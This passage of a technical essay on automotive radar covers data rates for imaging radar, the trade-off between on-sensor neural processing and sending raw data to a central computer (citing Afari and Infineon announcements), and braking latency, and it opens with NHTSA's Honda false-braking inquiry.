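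The largest American inquiry into false braking concerns Honda. NHTSA opened it in February 2022 and upgraded it in April 2024 to an engineering analysis, a later stage that can end in a recall request. The analysis covers nearly three million CR-Vs and Accords, which have both a radar and a camera. Such inquiries start from complaints by drivers, who can describe the braking but can't identify the sensor or processing step that triggered it, so the upgrade isn't evidence against radar, let alone a particular kind of radar classifier.

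### How much data an imaging radar produces

A car's hardware limits what data a future classifier can receive. A network can use raw samples only if the car can move them from the receiver to the processor that runs the network.

The radar behind the RADIal dataset, with its 256 chirps, 512 samples per chirp and 16 receivers, is a convenient example. According to *RAVEN*, each sample is complex, meaning that it consists of two numbers. If each number takes 16 bits, one frame contains

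256 × 512 × 16 × 2 × 16 bits = 67 million bits

or 8.4 megabytes. At twenty frames per second, a usual rate for braking, the radar produces 1.34 gigabits per second. The Fourier transforms for range and velocity don't reduce this, because they return as many numbers as they receive.

A reflection list is far smaller. Each reflection takes 10 bytes, assuming two bytes for each of five values (range, velocity, two angles and strength). The size of the list depends on how many of the 131,072 cells in the range-Doppler grid exceed the CFAR threshold. The shares and F1 scores in the table come from the experiment with CFAR thresholds by Alsharif and colleagues.

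| Data sent to the next processor | Size per frame | Rate at 20 frames per second | F1 on RADIal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 8.4 MB | 1,340 Mbit/s | – |
| Reflections from 30.8% of cells | 404 kB | 65 Mbit/s | 91.5 |
| Reflections from 5.7% of cells | 75 kB | 12 Mbit/s | 90.2 |
| Reflections from 0.7% of cells | 9 kB | 1.5 Mbit/s | 81.0 |

The shortest list is about 1/900 the size of the raw samples, so the slow, cheap data bus found in every car can carry it. The list with 5.7% of the cells needs eight times the capacity, which an ordinary automotive Ethernet link can easily provide, and it closes most of the gap to the best score. Thirty crops of 32 by 32 cells, enough for a classifier like DeepHybrid, would add about 5 megabits per second at one byte per cell. A car can therefore give a neural network much more information than a strict threshold leaves, without needing a gigabit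 link.

Finer range resolution increases the raw data rate. A radar with 4 GHz of bandwidth, which new chips can cover, can separate objects less than 4 centimetres apart in range. To cover the same 90 metres as the 850 MHz example radar, each receiver would need almost five times as many samples per chirp, and 16 receivers would then produce more than 6 gigabits per second.

The RADIal radar would also fill about 30 petabytes of storage over the 50,000 hours of test driving that a carmaker might need, compared with nearly four petabytes for the smaller example radar described earlier.

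### Processing inside the sensor

One way to avoid the wide link is to run the network in the radar itself. On 23 October 2026 the Chinese company Afari Technology (千里科技) presented a radar with a built-in neural processor that can perform 10 trillion operations per second. RFID世界网's *原生AI，毫米波雷达第四个入场* (2026), a Chinese trade report, describes it as the first radar for series production that detects and classifies objects on board. These claims about the product come from the seller's side.

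At twenty frames per second, the processor can perform at most 500 billion operations per frame, and real chips rarely reach their theoretical speed. FFT-RadNet, one of the heavier networks tested on RADIal, needs about 147 billion multiply-adds, or 294 billion operations if each multiplication and addition counts separately. That is nearly 60% of the theoretical capacity. Calculating angles for every cell of a high-definition radar takes 498 billion operations by Rebut and colleagues' count, which would use almost all of it. RAVEN would need less than 1%. A designer therefore has room for a network that starts from unthresholded data, provided it needs relatively few operations.

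According to the trade report, Afari's radar sends the car's main computer structured features instead of a plain point cloud. The report relies on the familiar argument that conventional processing loses information, and it calls the radar's advantages theoretical. It gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparison with a CFAR chain. It also doesn't say whether the radar still uses formulas for the Fourier transforms or any later step.

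Afari also promotes over-the-air updates, which would let it improve the network in cars already sold, though each update would reduce the value of earlier test driving. According to the report, the radar will probably appear first in cars from the Geely group, many of which already use Afari's driving software, but the report doesn't name a model. Other carmakers would have to adapt their systems to the radar's output format.

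### Sending early data to a central computer

The alternative is a sensor with little more than the antennas and the receiver, often called a satellite radar or radar head. RF Globalnet's *Infineon Advances Centralized Automotive Radar With 4Tx/4Rx RASIC CTRX8144FS*, published on 25 November 2026, announces a chip for this design from the German manufacturer Infineon. The chip has four transmitters and four receivers and sends raw data to a central computer at up to 1.2 gigabits per second per interface lane.

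Four such chips would provide the 16 receivers of the RADIal radar. Each would produce 17 million bits per frame, or 0.34 gigabits per second on average. But if the measurement takes 16 milliseconds and the chip can't store a frame, it has to send the data as they arrive, at about 1.05 gigabits per second. One lane is just fast enough for that. At the chip's maximum bandwidth of 4 GHz and the same range, each chip would need at least five lanes, or enough memory to spread the transfer over the pause between measurements.

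A car with one 16-receiver front radar and four corner radars with four receivers each would send an average of about 2.7 gigabits per second to the central computer, which could process the data from all five radars together. Andreas Kopetz, who heads Infineon's radar products, says the design removes the sensor's memory and computing limits and can improve range, sensitivity and the separation of objects. Infineon has a commercial interest in these claims, and the announcement contains no measurements to support them.

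Central processing would also make it easier to record raw samples for testing later versions of a classifier. A radar that outputs finished objects would need a separate connection to supply those samples. But a fault in the central computer could disable several radars at once, while a radar with its own processor might keep working. Afari's radar supports both central and onboard processing, which the trade report explains as a way to serve carmakers during the transition between the two designs.

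Delay matters for both. At the workshop that Driving Vision News covered, the carmaker Stellantis put the delay for sensing, combining sensor data and deciding at 210 to 340 milliseconds, with another 250 milliseconds for the brakes to build up pressure. In the test with the hidden child at 50 km/h, a car that brakes at 0.9 g would then have about 0.2 to 0.35 seconds left for observation, enough for four to seven radar measurements. The earlier calculation, which ignored computing time, allowed ten. A network that improves its answer by waiting for more frames would gain little in this test, wherever it runs.

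Neither design determines which steps a network performs. A central computer can run the same Fourier transforms, CFAR detector and Kalman filter as an old radar on a faster processor, and according to its announcement, Infineon leaves the choice of software to its customers. A neural processor inside the sensor can run a network that classifies crops chosen by formulas or one that replaces the whole processing chain. Once these products reach the road, their effect on crashes will take years to measure. The PARTS report of August 2026 relies on crashes up to September 2023, more than three years before either announcement.
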